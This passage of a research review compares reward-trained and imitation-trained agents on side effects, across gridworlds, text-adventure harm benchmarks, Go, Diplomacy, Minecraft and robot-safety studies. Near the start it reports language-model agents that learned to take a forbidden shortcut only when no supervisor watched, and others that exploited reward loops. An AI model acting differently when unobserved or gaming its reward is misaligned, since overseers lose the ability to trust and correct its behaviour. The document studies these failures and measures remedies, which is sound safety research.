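| Boat Race, after: visible | back-and-forth loop | back-and-forth loop | 22 | 22 |
| Boat Race, after: hidden | back-and-forth loop | back-and-forth loop | near 0 | near 0 |

The 7B scores for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs because the third stalled. The 14B runs on both tasks stopped before fully converging.

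Before training, the visible score was at most 6 points above the hidden one, with the largest difference for the 7B model in Absent Supervisor. After training, there was a large gap in both tasks. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that optimizing the reward produced the gap and that it was not already present in the models.

The starting point matters here, because a score of −50 means that the model used all 50 steps without reaching the goal. An agent that wanders aimlessly has little opportunity to take a forbidden shortcut. Training also raised the hidden score, from about −56 to 10 at 7B and from −62.5 to 25 at 14B, because that score includes the points for finishing. The experiment shows that the models learned the task in an unsafe way, but not that reward training reduced the safety of a model that could already do the task.

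The 7B and 14B models both have a gap of 15 points between visible and hidden scores. An agent would have this gap if it crossed the tile once in every unsupervised episode, losing 30 hidden points in half of all episodes. The 14B model's visible score of 40 is too high for it to have been punished often, so it must have learned to avoid the tile in most supervised episodes. On these figures, the larger model mostly avoided the harm that the reward punished but did the unpunished harm as often as the smaller one.

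### Remedies that did not close the gap

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, meaning that a competent model settles on the first rewarding strategy it finds and never tries the safe one. They tested several remedies:

- Comparing individual actions taken from the same situation, instead of giving a whole attempt the same credit, led to the same behavior in Absent Supervisor.
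- A prompt that encouraged the model to explore and to question the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for randomness in the model's output left the unsafe strategies in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Poor exploration explains the Boat Race result well. Laps and the back-and-forth loop earn the same reward, and training favored the loop only because the models found it first and never sampled a full lap. Poor exploration explains Absent Supervisor less well, because crossing the tile earns more when the supervisor is absent. An agent that explored perfectly would find the safe route and still cross the tile, so better exploration alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

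The other two training tasks have no separate hidden score. Models of all four sizes learned to avoid lava after its position changed. In a task set on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning also ended the episode early, so they received fewer one-point penalties. In one run, the 14B model learned to reach the real goal.

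### The box task without training

Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on the box-pushing task, so their study does not directly measure side effects under reinforcement learning. They tested only finished models on it:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
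| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao don't consider these differences large. But the penalty for a badly placed box is at most 10 points, so the models must have left the box against a wall or in a corner in most episodes. All of these models had already been through their developers' training, so we can't tell where the habit came from. The prompt also didn't indicate that anyone cared about the box.

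Hidden scores can also overstate a model's safety. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect and walked onto it.

Gallego came closer to testing what reward does in the box task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted the task in three rounds of three episodes, rewriting their own instructions after each round based on the results. Their weights never changed, so this is not reinforcement learning, though it also improves behavior by trial and reward. With fixed instructions, the median hidden scores were 38 for Claude and 35 for Gemini. When the models revised their instructions using reward alone, both medians were 35. When they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, both reached the safe score of 43.

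The models mostly pushed the box into the corner from the start, so reflection could not make them much worse. In the reward-only version, the model also saw "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when it had jammed the box, which may have encouraged the behavior.

Gallego's text tasks show more clearly that the result depends on which behavior earns more reward. In a database task, overwriting the old structure earned 2 extra visible points but lost data, and both models still did it in every episode after reflecting on reward alone. In a document-review task, skimming earned less than careful reading, and the same kind of reflection eliminated the skimming. Boat Race did not fit this pattern. Claude's median run there started with safe laps and ended with worse visible and hidden scores.

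### The missing imitation baseline

Nearly all of these experiments compare a reward-trained agent with a random agent, an earlier version of itself, or an agent trained on a modified reward. They don't include an agent trained on demonstrations, so they can't show whether imitation would have caused less damage.

Comparing imitation with reinforcement learning would be almost trivial in the box task because the grid never changes. A model that copied the seven-step route would score 43 on both measures, and one that copied a hurried demonstrator would get the box stuck. SafeLife would be a more informative test because people can play it and every level is different. A model that imitated careful players might learn to avoid green patterns in general. But it might also misplace one cell, set off a collapse that none of the recordings show, and do worse than an agent that had practiced on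 boards it had already disturbed.

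## Games that compare reward-trained agents with human play

Games that people have played for years can supply part of the baseline that the gridworld experiments lack. A model trained on players' walkthroughs, game records and videos shows roughly how an agent that imitates people would behave. Most of the systems below date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how current models behave, though they are useful as history and for the mechanisms they illustrate.

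### Text adventures with labeled harms

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s into a test of harmful behavior. In these games, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "open the door". Players earn points for solving puzzles and advancing the story. Harmful actions often don't affect the score, and sometimes they raise it. One game, for example, gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by the study's labels.

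To create the labels, a team of students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marking every place where something morally relevant could happen. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its degree of seriousness from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft or injury as 2, and trespassing or lying as 1. A failed attempt counts one degree less than the completed act, but never less than 1. An act that is bad in itself gets a label even if the situation might justify it. When two annotators independently labeled 42 scenes, they agreed on the degree 95% of the time. An episode's harm score is the sum of the degrees of all bad acts that affect others.

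The main reward-trained agent, CALM, had two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, was trained on human walkthroughs of other text games and proposed commands. A second network learned by reinforcement learning which proposals would earn the most points. The random agent received the same kind of proposals, but its second network was untrained, so it picked more or less arbitrarily among commands a human player might type. This makes it a crude imitator of human players, and the difference between the two agents shows the effect of training on reward.

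| Player | Harm per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among humanlike commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Reward-trained (CALM) | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward-trained, with a learned "conscience" | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward-trained, labeled harms effectively banned | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert human walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Reward training increased harm by 14% and quadrupled progress. Two games account for the whole increase in harm, and average harm across the other 23 fell very slightly. In Moonmist, harm rose from 4.69 to 9.31 while the agent's share of the points rose from 3% to 9%. In Starcross, harm rose from 4.34 to 10.76, but the agent never earned a positive average score, so success can't explain the harm there.

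The third and fourth rows are more informative because the random agent and CALM did not make equal progress. The conscience was a separate language model, trained on human judgments about everyday situations, that discouraged the agent from actions it classed as immoral. It cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the true labels instead of the model's predictions, harm fell by 96% and the agent still kept nearly all of its progress, so almost none of CALM's harm was necessary for the points it earned. CALM also earned most of its points early in an episode but did harm at a nearly constant rate throughout, which suggests that it did damage while wandering around, not because it had learned that damage earned points.

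This might change if the agents could play well. The human experts avoided most unnecessary harm but still accumulated 14.12 points of harm while finishing the games, more per step than CALM did. An agent that imitated the walkthroughs perfectly would do the same. An agent that completes less than 4% of a game rarely reaches the places where the story requires a theft or a killing.

The harm score also covers more than side effects. It includes destroyed property and damage to the environment, but also lies, rudeness and thefts that a puzzle requires. The harm that disappeared with almost no loss of points best fits the definition of a side effect.

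### MACHIAVELLI and the problem of equal scores

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, uses 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a list. Its labels fall into three groups. Ethical violations are acts such as deception, stealing, killing and spying. Power measures the player's influence through money, physical effects, social standing and other people's well-being. Disutility counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.

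Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of ten games and compared it with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model not trained on the games. Points are a percentage of those available. The other columns are relative to random play, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
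| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Reward-trained, with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2, told to maximize points | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Llama 2, told to behave morally | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Llama 2, which was trained on human text, did much less harm than the reward-trained agent, but it barely outscored random play and did about as much harm as random play did. The comparison doesn't show how a language model would behave if it played as well as the reward-trained agent.

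The second and third rows come closer to a comparison at equal scores. The agent with a conscience had the same architecture as the ordinary agent, but during training a separate model estimated how harmful each action was and lowered the value the agent assigned to harmful ones. It earned 93% as many points as the ordinary agent, and its violations were only 6% above random play, compared with 62% for the ordinary agent. As in the older text adventures, most of the extra harm was not needed for the score. But both agents learned from reward, so the result is not evidence about imitation.

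A few games could also account for much of the average of 162 for killing, because the results varied widely between games. The standard deviation for killing was 190, and for most labels the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

Another experiment in the study gives further reason for doubt. Mujtaba and colleagues steered the trained agent by mixing its choices with those of a classifier for one type of violation at a time. With a weight of 0.2 on a classifier that avoided the violation, agents scored 19.2 points and averaged 106 for all violations, compared with 19.3 points and 108 at the same weight when the classifier sought the violation out. Even the agent steered toward killing killed less often than the unsteered one (117 compared with 162). Most of the drop from 162 therefore came from disturbing the agent's choices, regardless of direction. This may be because the unsteered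 agent followed a few long or repetitive routes through some games and so passed more labeled scenes. The study's tool for viewing playthroughs showed loops that lengthened some of them.

MACHIAVELLI measures social wrongdoing more than side effects. It has a label for vandalism, which covers destroying, damaging or using up other people's resources, but Mujtaba and colleagues concentrated on the ten most common violations, which did not include vandalism. Players cannot get past some scenes without committing a violation, so not every violation is a side effect.

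### Modern language models in the same adventures

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models, current in mid-2025, on the same 25 older adventures. Each model had up to 500 steps per game and could return to any earlier point. In one version of the test, it also had the official hint booklets. The study measured progress by story checkpoints, because the games' own points reflect it poorly, and measured harm with the existing labels.

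These models got much further than CALM, and with hints, several of them happened to make almost equal progress:

| Model | Progress with hints | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.5% | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |

Grok 4 did 1.8 times as much harm as o3 for about the same progress, so skill at the game doesn't determine how much harm a model does. But these models are finished products from four companies, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

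The human walkthroughs, played from the beginning, finish the games with an average harm of 22.8. GPT-5, the best model in the study, reached 70% progress with a harm score of 21.8. This comparison is weak evidence because the walkthrough writers knew every solution in advance and the two studies may count the labels differently.

Longer runs support the idea that wandering causes harm. When Phan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 800 steps instead of 500, without hints, its progress rose from 23.2% to 25.4% while its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. With hints, GPT-5's progress rose from 70.0% to 74.7% and its harm from 21.8 to 34.7. But the totals may overstate lasting harm, because a model that can restore an earlier save has less reason to avoid a destructive experiment.

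Both benchmarks were still used to test newer models in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard that ranks models by their average score on these two benchmarks and four other tests, including tests of overconfidence and jailbreak resistance, so a model's rank is a poor measure of its side effects.

### Go and the margin of victory

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. The second player usually gets 7.5 extra points, and the half point prevents ties. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on who won.

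Commentators on AlphaGo's games against itself noticed that the winning side often gave away points near the end. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left and finish ahead by 0.5, the smallest possible margin.

The reward explains why. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value of a move that leads to a win with probability $p$ is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1,$$

and the margin does not appear in it. This has two separate consequences. A program that is ahead by ten points should give up eight of them if that raises its chance of winning from 97% to 98%. That is a real trade between something the reward counts and something it doesn't, as in the incomplete-reward theorem. But when every reasonable move wins with near certainty, the program has no reason to prefer the move that keeps more points, and small errors in its estimates can decide which one it plays. Some of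 AlphaGo's loose moves seem to have been of this second kind, because they gave up points without making the position any safer.

Human players show some of the same behavior. Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that strong players of many strategy games choose simpler options when they are winning and seek complications when they are losing. A model trained to imitate human games would probably also play some safe, slightly wasteful moves, though it would have less reason to make pointless ones.

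Wu's program KataGo learned entirely by playing against itself, like AlphaGo's successors, but it also valued the score. To the value of winning or losing, Wu added

$$u_{\text{score}}(x)=c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the final margin, $x_0$ the margin the program expects when it starts thinking about a move, $b$ the width of the board, and $c$ the importance of the score. For most of the main training run, $c$ was 0.4.

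On a full-sized board, where $b$ is 19, one point near the expected margin is worth about as much as 0.7 percentage points of winning probability. If KataGo's expected margin is a 10.5-point win, a certain win by 0.5 points is worth about 6 percentage points less than a certain win by 10.5. The curve flattens far from the expected margin, so even a hundred extra points are worth only about 18 percentage points, and the program has little incentive to gamble on an enormous victory.

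Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for handicap games, in which one side starts far behind. A program rewarded only for winning has the same difficulty when it is almost certain to lose as when it is almost certain to win, because all its moves look about equally good.

AlphaGo's lost points harmed nobody, so they are evidence about its style of play rather than side effects. But they show that an agent can be superhuman at what its reward measures and still neglect something closely related. A penalty for broken vases would work like KataGo's extra term, but the designer would have to know beforehand that vases were at risk.

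### Diplomacy and staying close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They all move at the same time, and an attack often needs another player's support, so success depends on what the others expect. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so they rely on shared conventions about what a move means.

Copies of one agent trained by self-play can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but that no human player would recognize. By contrast, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that models trained to copy human players are often weaker than those players in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Starting self-play from an imitation model improved results against humanlike opponents, but the agent may still become less humanlike as it trains.

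*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a method called piKL, which charges the agent for departing from human play while it searches for a good move. If $Q(a)$ is the expected reward of move $a$ and $\tau$ is a policy trained to imitate people, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

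With the other players' behavior held fixed, the solution is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose a conventional move 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, and the odd move is worth 0.05 more. The agent plays the odd move 15% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and 94% of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. If the two moves are worth the same, the agent keeps the human proportions of 90 to 10 for any positive $\lambda$.

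This last case is the most relevant to side effects. When the reward doesn't favor one action over another, the agent acts as people do, and nobody has to specify which human habits matter. KataGo's score term fixes one known omission, while the penalty in piKL covers every habit that the imitation model has learned. The penalty protects a habit less when breaking it earns a high reward. A KL penalty also has other limits when the imitation model is uncertain about what people would never do.

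In chess and Go, the method won more than 85% of games against the imitation model and also predicted human moves more accurately. Both probably improved because people are trying to win too, so a little search corrects blunders that the imitation model makes but the people it learned from would not. In Diplomacy, with one setting, the method predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and raised the win rate against the best existing agents by a factor of 1.4. With another setting, it beat search without the penalty and still played much more like a human.

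These figures come from search at the time of play, not from reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how training on a reward changes a model's behavior. The later Diplomacy work combined search with reinforcement learning. It also replaced the single penalty strength $\lambda$ with a range of strengths, in an algorithm called DiL-piKL.

Agreement with human moves measures similarity in playing style. An unusual order in Diplomacy does no damage outside the game, though it may confuse an ally who expected the conventional one. Still, the results suggest that an agent can become much more skilled while keeping human habits, whether careful or careless.

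### Minecraft and the loss of imitated skills

*RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning preserved most of a model's earlier abilities even without a penalty for diverging from the original model. An older experiment in Minecraft had the opposite result. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a model of half a billion parameters to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to collect a sequence of items, each of which helps the player make later ones. This training included a penalty for KL divergence from the imitation model.

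When the researchers removed the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which are all early items. The researchers think that while the agent was learning to chop wood and make planks more reliably, it probably forgot later skills it had learned from people, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

The lost skills carried no penalty and would have earned reward if the agent had got far enough to use them. They seem to have disappeared because the agent was not yet practicing them. A careful habit, such as walking around other players' crops, could disappear in the same way, and it would be harder to recover because it would not earn reward at any stage. The experiment counted items and did not measure damage, so this point about side effects is an inference. The experiment is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always keep an agent close to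 its starting point without help, at least when a task has many stages and the early ones dominate the first part of training.

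## Robots and self-driving cars

Several robotics studies have measured the physical damage robots do before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the robots in these studies run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), most such models learn by imitating demonstrations. Developers can then train them further with a reward for completing the task, a penalty for damage, or both. If the training penalizes collisions, avoiding them is part of the reward, so a drop in collisions is not evidence about unrewarded behavior.

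### Task reward in simulated homes

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated household robot on three tasks: finding an object in a home with several rooms, picking up an object in front of it, and fetching an object, which combines the two. They counted safety violations, such as bumping into furniture, knocking over fragile items near the target or touching a lit stove. If the robot kept driving into a door, each step counted as another violation.

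The table gives each policy's success rate and average cost per attempt. The first policy, SPOC, learned only by imitation. The second also trained by reinforcement learning on task success alone, using the FLaRe method. The last two are versions of SPOC that received correct object detections from the simulator.

| Policy | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
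| Imitation, then task reward | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Imitation with detections, version S | 81.5%, cost 23.5 | 90.0%, cost 13.9 | 59.7%, cost 40.1 |
| Imitation with detections, version L | 84.9%, cost 17.5 | 91.8%, cost 3.9 | 56.1%, cost 26.6 |

The reward-trained policy succeeded more often than plain imitation on every task. Its measured damage per attempt was slightly lower for finding objects, almost a third lower for picking them up, and three times as high for fetching them. But its damage per successful attempt was lower on all three tasks, at 15 compared with 31 for finding, 8 compared with 12 for picking up, and 72 compared with 100 for fetching. The reward-trained robot would therefore do less damage in fetching a given number of objects, but three times as much over a given number of fetching attempts.

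The two versions with detections succeeded about as often as the reward-trained policy, so the damage they did can be compared at nearly equal success. The reward-trained policy did less damage than both when finding objects, fell between them when picking up, and did more damage than both when fetching, by 8% and 63%. The versions with detections had information that the reward-trained policy lacked, and they used different vision systems, so training may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the results suggest that neither kind of training is consistently safer when success is equal.

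The difference was larger when the robot could not succeed. Zhang and colleagues used unfamiliar instructions and goals to make almost every attempt fail. The average cost was 14.6 for the imitation policy and 71.7 for the reward-trained policy, largely because of risky behavior such as repeated collisions. A robot rewarded for success may learn to keep trying but never learn when to stop, though they did not test this explanation. If so, average damage on solvable tasks understates the risk of giving such a robot an impossible task.

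### Constrained training

Constrained training maximizes reward subject to a limit on expected cost:

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le b,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $b$ the limit. Algorithms usually turn this into a search for the right penalty strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\bigl[-J_r(\theta)+\lambda\,(J_c(\theta)-b)\bigr].$$

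Training alternates between updating the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost and updating $\lambda$ itself. $\lambda$ goes up if the average cost is above the limit and down if it is below, but never below zero. Suppose the limit is 2 collisions per trip, and each update changes $\lambda$ by 0.05 for every collision above or below it. If the robot averages 5 collisions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15. If it averages 1, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05. The developer chooses an acceptable amount of damage instead of guessing how large a penalty will achieve it.

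Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the reward-trained policy's cost. They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward.

| Training after imitation | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Task reward with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Task reward with a cost limit | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

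With the limit, the robot did 84% less total damage across the three tasks than with task reward alone, and it succeeded slightly more often. So the reward-trained robot could have succeeded without most of the damage it did. Similarly, the text-adventure agents kept nearly all their points when experimenters banned labeled harms. The fixed penalty reduced damage on two tasks but also reduced success on both.

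The limit also worked when the task was impossible, where the constrained policy's average cost was only 2.2. But it depended on the training environment. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple single rooms without the special hazards, it couldn't learn to avoid them. The cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and success fell to 64.5%.

A limit on average cost can still allow rare disasters. A robot that makes 99 trips without a collision and has 200 collisions on the hundredth averages 2 collisions per trip, which is within the limit in the example. *VLSA* (2025) similarly objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce boundaries while the robot is running. In ordinary tests, at least, the constrained robot's worst attempts were far less severe than the reward-trained policy's, and the upper end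 of its cost distribution was 1/35 as high.

Constrained training of this kind requires someone to define what counts as damage. Attainable utility preservation doesn't, because it penalizes changes in what an agent could achieve. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to avoid damage when the objective includes doing so, but not that rewarding success alone has this effect.

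### Robot arms working around obstacles

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares several kinds of training, each applied to a copy of the same model, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The main test had 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as moving a bowl to a plate, with an obstacle near the target object.

Two of the methods were model-free, meaning the policy practiced without a learned model of the world. The others were model-based, so the policy practiced in video that a neural network generated to predict the results of its actions. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's averages and its results for individual tasks.

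| Training after imitation | Success | Success without collision | Share of successes without collision | All attempts without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 39.0% | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Task reward, model-free (PPO) | 54.1% | 39.9% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| Task reward, model-based (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74.0% | 64.4% |
| Task reward, model-based (WoVR) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 74.3% | 59.5% |
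| Cost limit, model-free (SafeVLA) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 82.9% | 71.3% |
| Cost limit, model-based (SafeDojo) | 64.5% | 53.3% | 82.6% | 72.8% |

About three-quarters of successes were collision-free after imitation and after each kind of training on task reward alone. With WMPO, the success rate rose by more than eight percentage points, but the collision-free share of successes barely changed. This resembles the earlier example, in which reinforcement learning removes failed deliveries but leaves the share of deliveries that break the vase unchanged. With a cost limit, the collision-free share rose to about 83%.

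The robot trained by imitation hit the obstacle in 36% of its attempts, even though the demonstrations contained no collisions. Compounding error is a plausible cause.

Policies with a cost limit had a smaller advantage when the obstacles were farther from the target but still in the arm's path, an arrangement not used in training. The share of successes without a collision was 83% for imitation and PPO, and 87–88% for the two constrained policies. But WoVR, which had no cost limit, also reached 88%, so the improvement may have another cause.

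In tests on real robot arms, a smaller share of successes were free of collisions for policies trained on task reward than for an imitation policy, though this may not mean that task reward made the robots less careful. Each policy made ten attempts at each of five tasks. The imitation policy succeeded 10 times, and 5 of those successes (50%) were free of collisions. The three policies trained on task reward succeeded 77 times in total, and 27 of those successes (35%) were free of collisions.

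The difference comes mainly from which tasks the policies could do. On the two easiest tasks, moving a bowl and selecting an apple, 4 of the imitation policy's 9 successes (44%) were collision-free, compared with 20 of 43 (47%) for the policies trained on task reward. The reward-trained policies also succeeded at harder tasks, such as stacking blocks, where the imitation policy almost always failed, and most of those successes involved a collision. The constrained policies did much better, with 18 collision-free successes out of 20 for SafeVLA's method and 35 out of 38 for SafeDojo.

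### How the penalty changes an update

SafeDojo's version of GRPO calculates one advantage for reward and another for cost, and combines them as

$$A_i=A_i^r-\eta A_i^c,$$

where $\eta$ is the adjustable penalty strength. In the earlier GRPO example, four of a robot's sixteen attempts delivered a box, each with an advantage of 1.73, and two of those four broke a vase. Suppose that breaking the vase costs 1 and that none of the failed attempts broke it. The cost advantage is then 2.65 for the two attempts that broke the vase and −0.38 for the others.

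With $\eta=0.2$, a careful delivery has a combined advantage of 1.81 and a careless one has 1.20, so training still makes careless deliveries more likely, but less so than careful ones. When $\eta$ is above about 0.65, a careless delivery has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

SafeDojo needed 750 simulated collision trajectories and 750 collision-free ones per group of four tasks to train its success and contact predictors. Removing the contact predictor reduced collision-free success on one task from 48% to 38%. The starting value of $\eta$ had a larger effect. On the same task, collision-free success was 38% with a value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training ran for only 20 to 100 updates, which left the algorithm little time to correct a poor starting value.

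### Safety labels for successful attempts

Rewarding a robot for success may not reduce the damage it causes, even when it almost never fails. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden safety scores to existing simulated robot tasks. A robot violates one rule if it moves a bystander object by more than 5 millimeters, and another if contact force exceeds 200 newtons. A rule applies only when the task doesn't require breaking it, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

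Fan and colleagues tested 16 policies trained by imitation and two trained by reinforcement learning on a set of tabletop tasks. The two reinforcement learning policies succeeded in 93.0% and 97.1% of attempts, and 21–22% of their successes broke a safety rule. Among the 13 imitation policies with success rates above 90%, 17% to 25% of successes broke a rule. The reinforcement learning policies were somewhat worse than most of these imitation policies but within the same range. The comparison is weak evidence about training because the policies are different finished models.

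Fan and colleagues then took one imitation-trained policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded in 99.5% of attempts on a set of tasks. From 1,600 of its attempts, they made 607 pairs that started from the same position. Both attempts in each pair succeeded, but only one was safe. They trained the policy to prefer the safe one using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell to 98.7%.

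A reward for success gives both attempts in each pair the same score, so it could not have produced this preference. The improvement came from safety labels, and training the policy on them did not require conventional reinforcement learning.

Robots may be unable to complete some of the tasks more safely. In one household task, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule. The task may require contact, or the rule may be too strict. Fan and colleagues leave this question open, because even the best observed policy is not enough to determine whether a safer solution exists.

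### Newer ways to define and avoid damage

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to avoid a constant trade-off between reward and cost. They train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The underlying value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\ell(s_t),$$

where $\ell(s_t)$ is positive when the robot is safe at time $t$ and negative when it is violating a rule, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. A robot speeding toward a table may not have touched anything yet, but if it can no longer stop, the value is already negative.

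When the critic rates the robot's planned action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training leaves out the task reward and pushes the policy toward safer actions. The safety signal comes from a separate vision-language model that scores images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The system needs this model only during training.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without any violation, followed by the average cost. The policies in the first column were fine-tuned without a safety mechanism.

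| Environment | No safety mechanism | SafeVLA's cost limit | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among obstacles | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.7 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| TurtleBot, a wheeled robot | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
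| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

ShieldVLA reduced cost by between 21% and 74% compared with SafeVLA's method. In a further experiment on the TurtleBot task, Tayal and Nambi used the same safety critic as an ordinary penalty instead of switching between objectives, which gave 33% clean success and a cost of 7.8. Most of the cost reduction on that task seems to have come from the richer safety signal, with the switching mainly helping the robot finish its task. When they instead trained the critic with a simple signal for whether a collision had occurred, cost fell to 2.8 but clean success fell to 31%. All the ShieldVLA results come from simulation.

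*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the imitation policy unchanged and adds a small controller that adjusts its movements. Reinforcement learning trains the controller with rewards for success and for staying near the path the imitation policy proposes, and a penalty for collisions. In six simulated settings with fixed or moving obstacles, the policy with the controller averaged 52.8% collision-free success, compared with 6.1% for the imitation policy $\pi_{0.5}$ alone and 17.1% for a version fine-tuned for obstacle avoidance. But the controller also received the position and size of each obstacle, so its advantage can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

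Demonstrations can also supply the safety limit itself. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains agents to infer unstated limits from expert demonstrations while also learning from a task reward. Its method reduced safety costs by 30% to 92%, depending on the environment, compared with an agent trained on reward alone. In one environment, a competing method reduced safety costs further but failed at the task.

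### Waymo's comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) concluded in *ChauffeurNet* that plain imitation could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples. They added artificial disturbances that put the car in dangerous situations, and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. These penalties were part of imitation training, so explicit safety signals don't require reinforcement learning in driving either.

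Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, made a larger comparison at Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely an existing driving program was to crash or nearly crash in them. The reward was

$$R=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\,0)+\mathrm{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0),$$

where $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, counted as negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car at least one meter from both other vehicles and the road's edge receives the maximum reward of zero, even if it is standing still or swerving.

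The combined method, BC-SAC, maximized this reward plus a weighted score for agreement with human drivers:

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Bigr]+\lambda\,E_{\text{human data}}[\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

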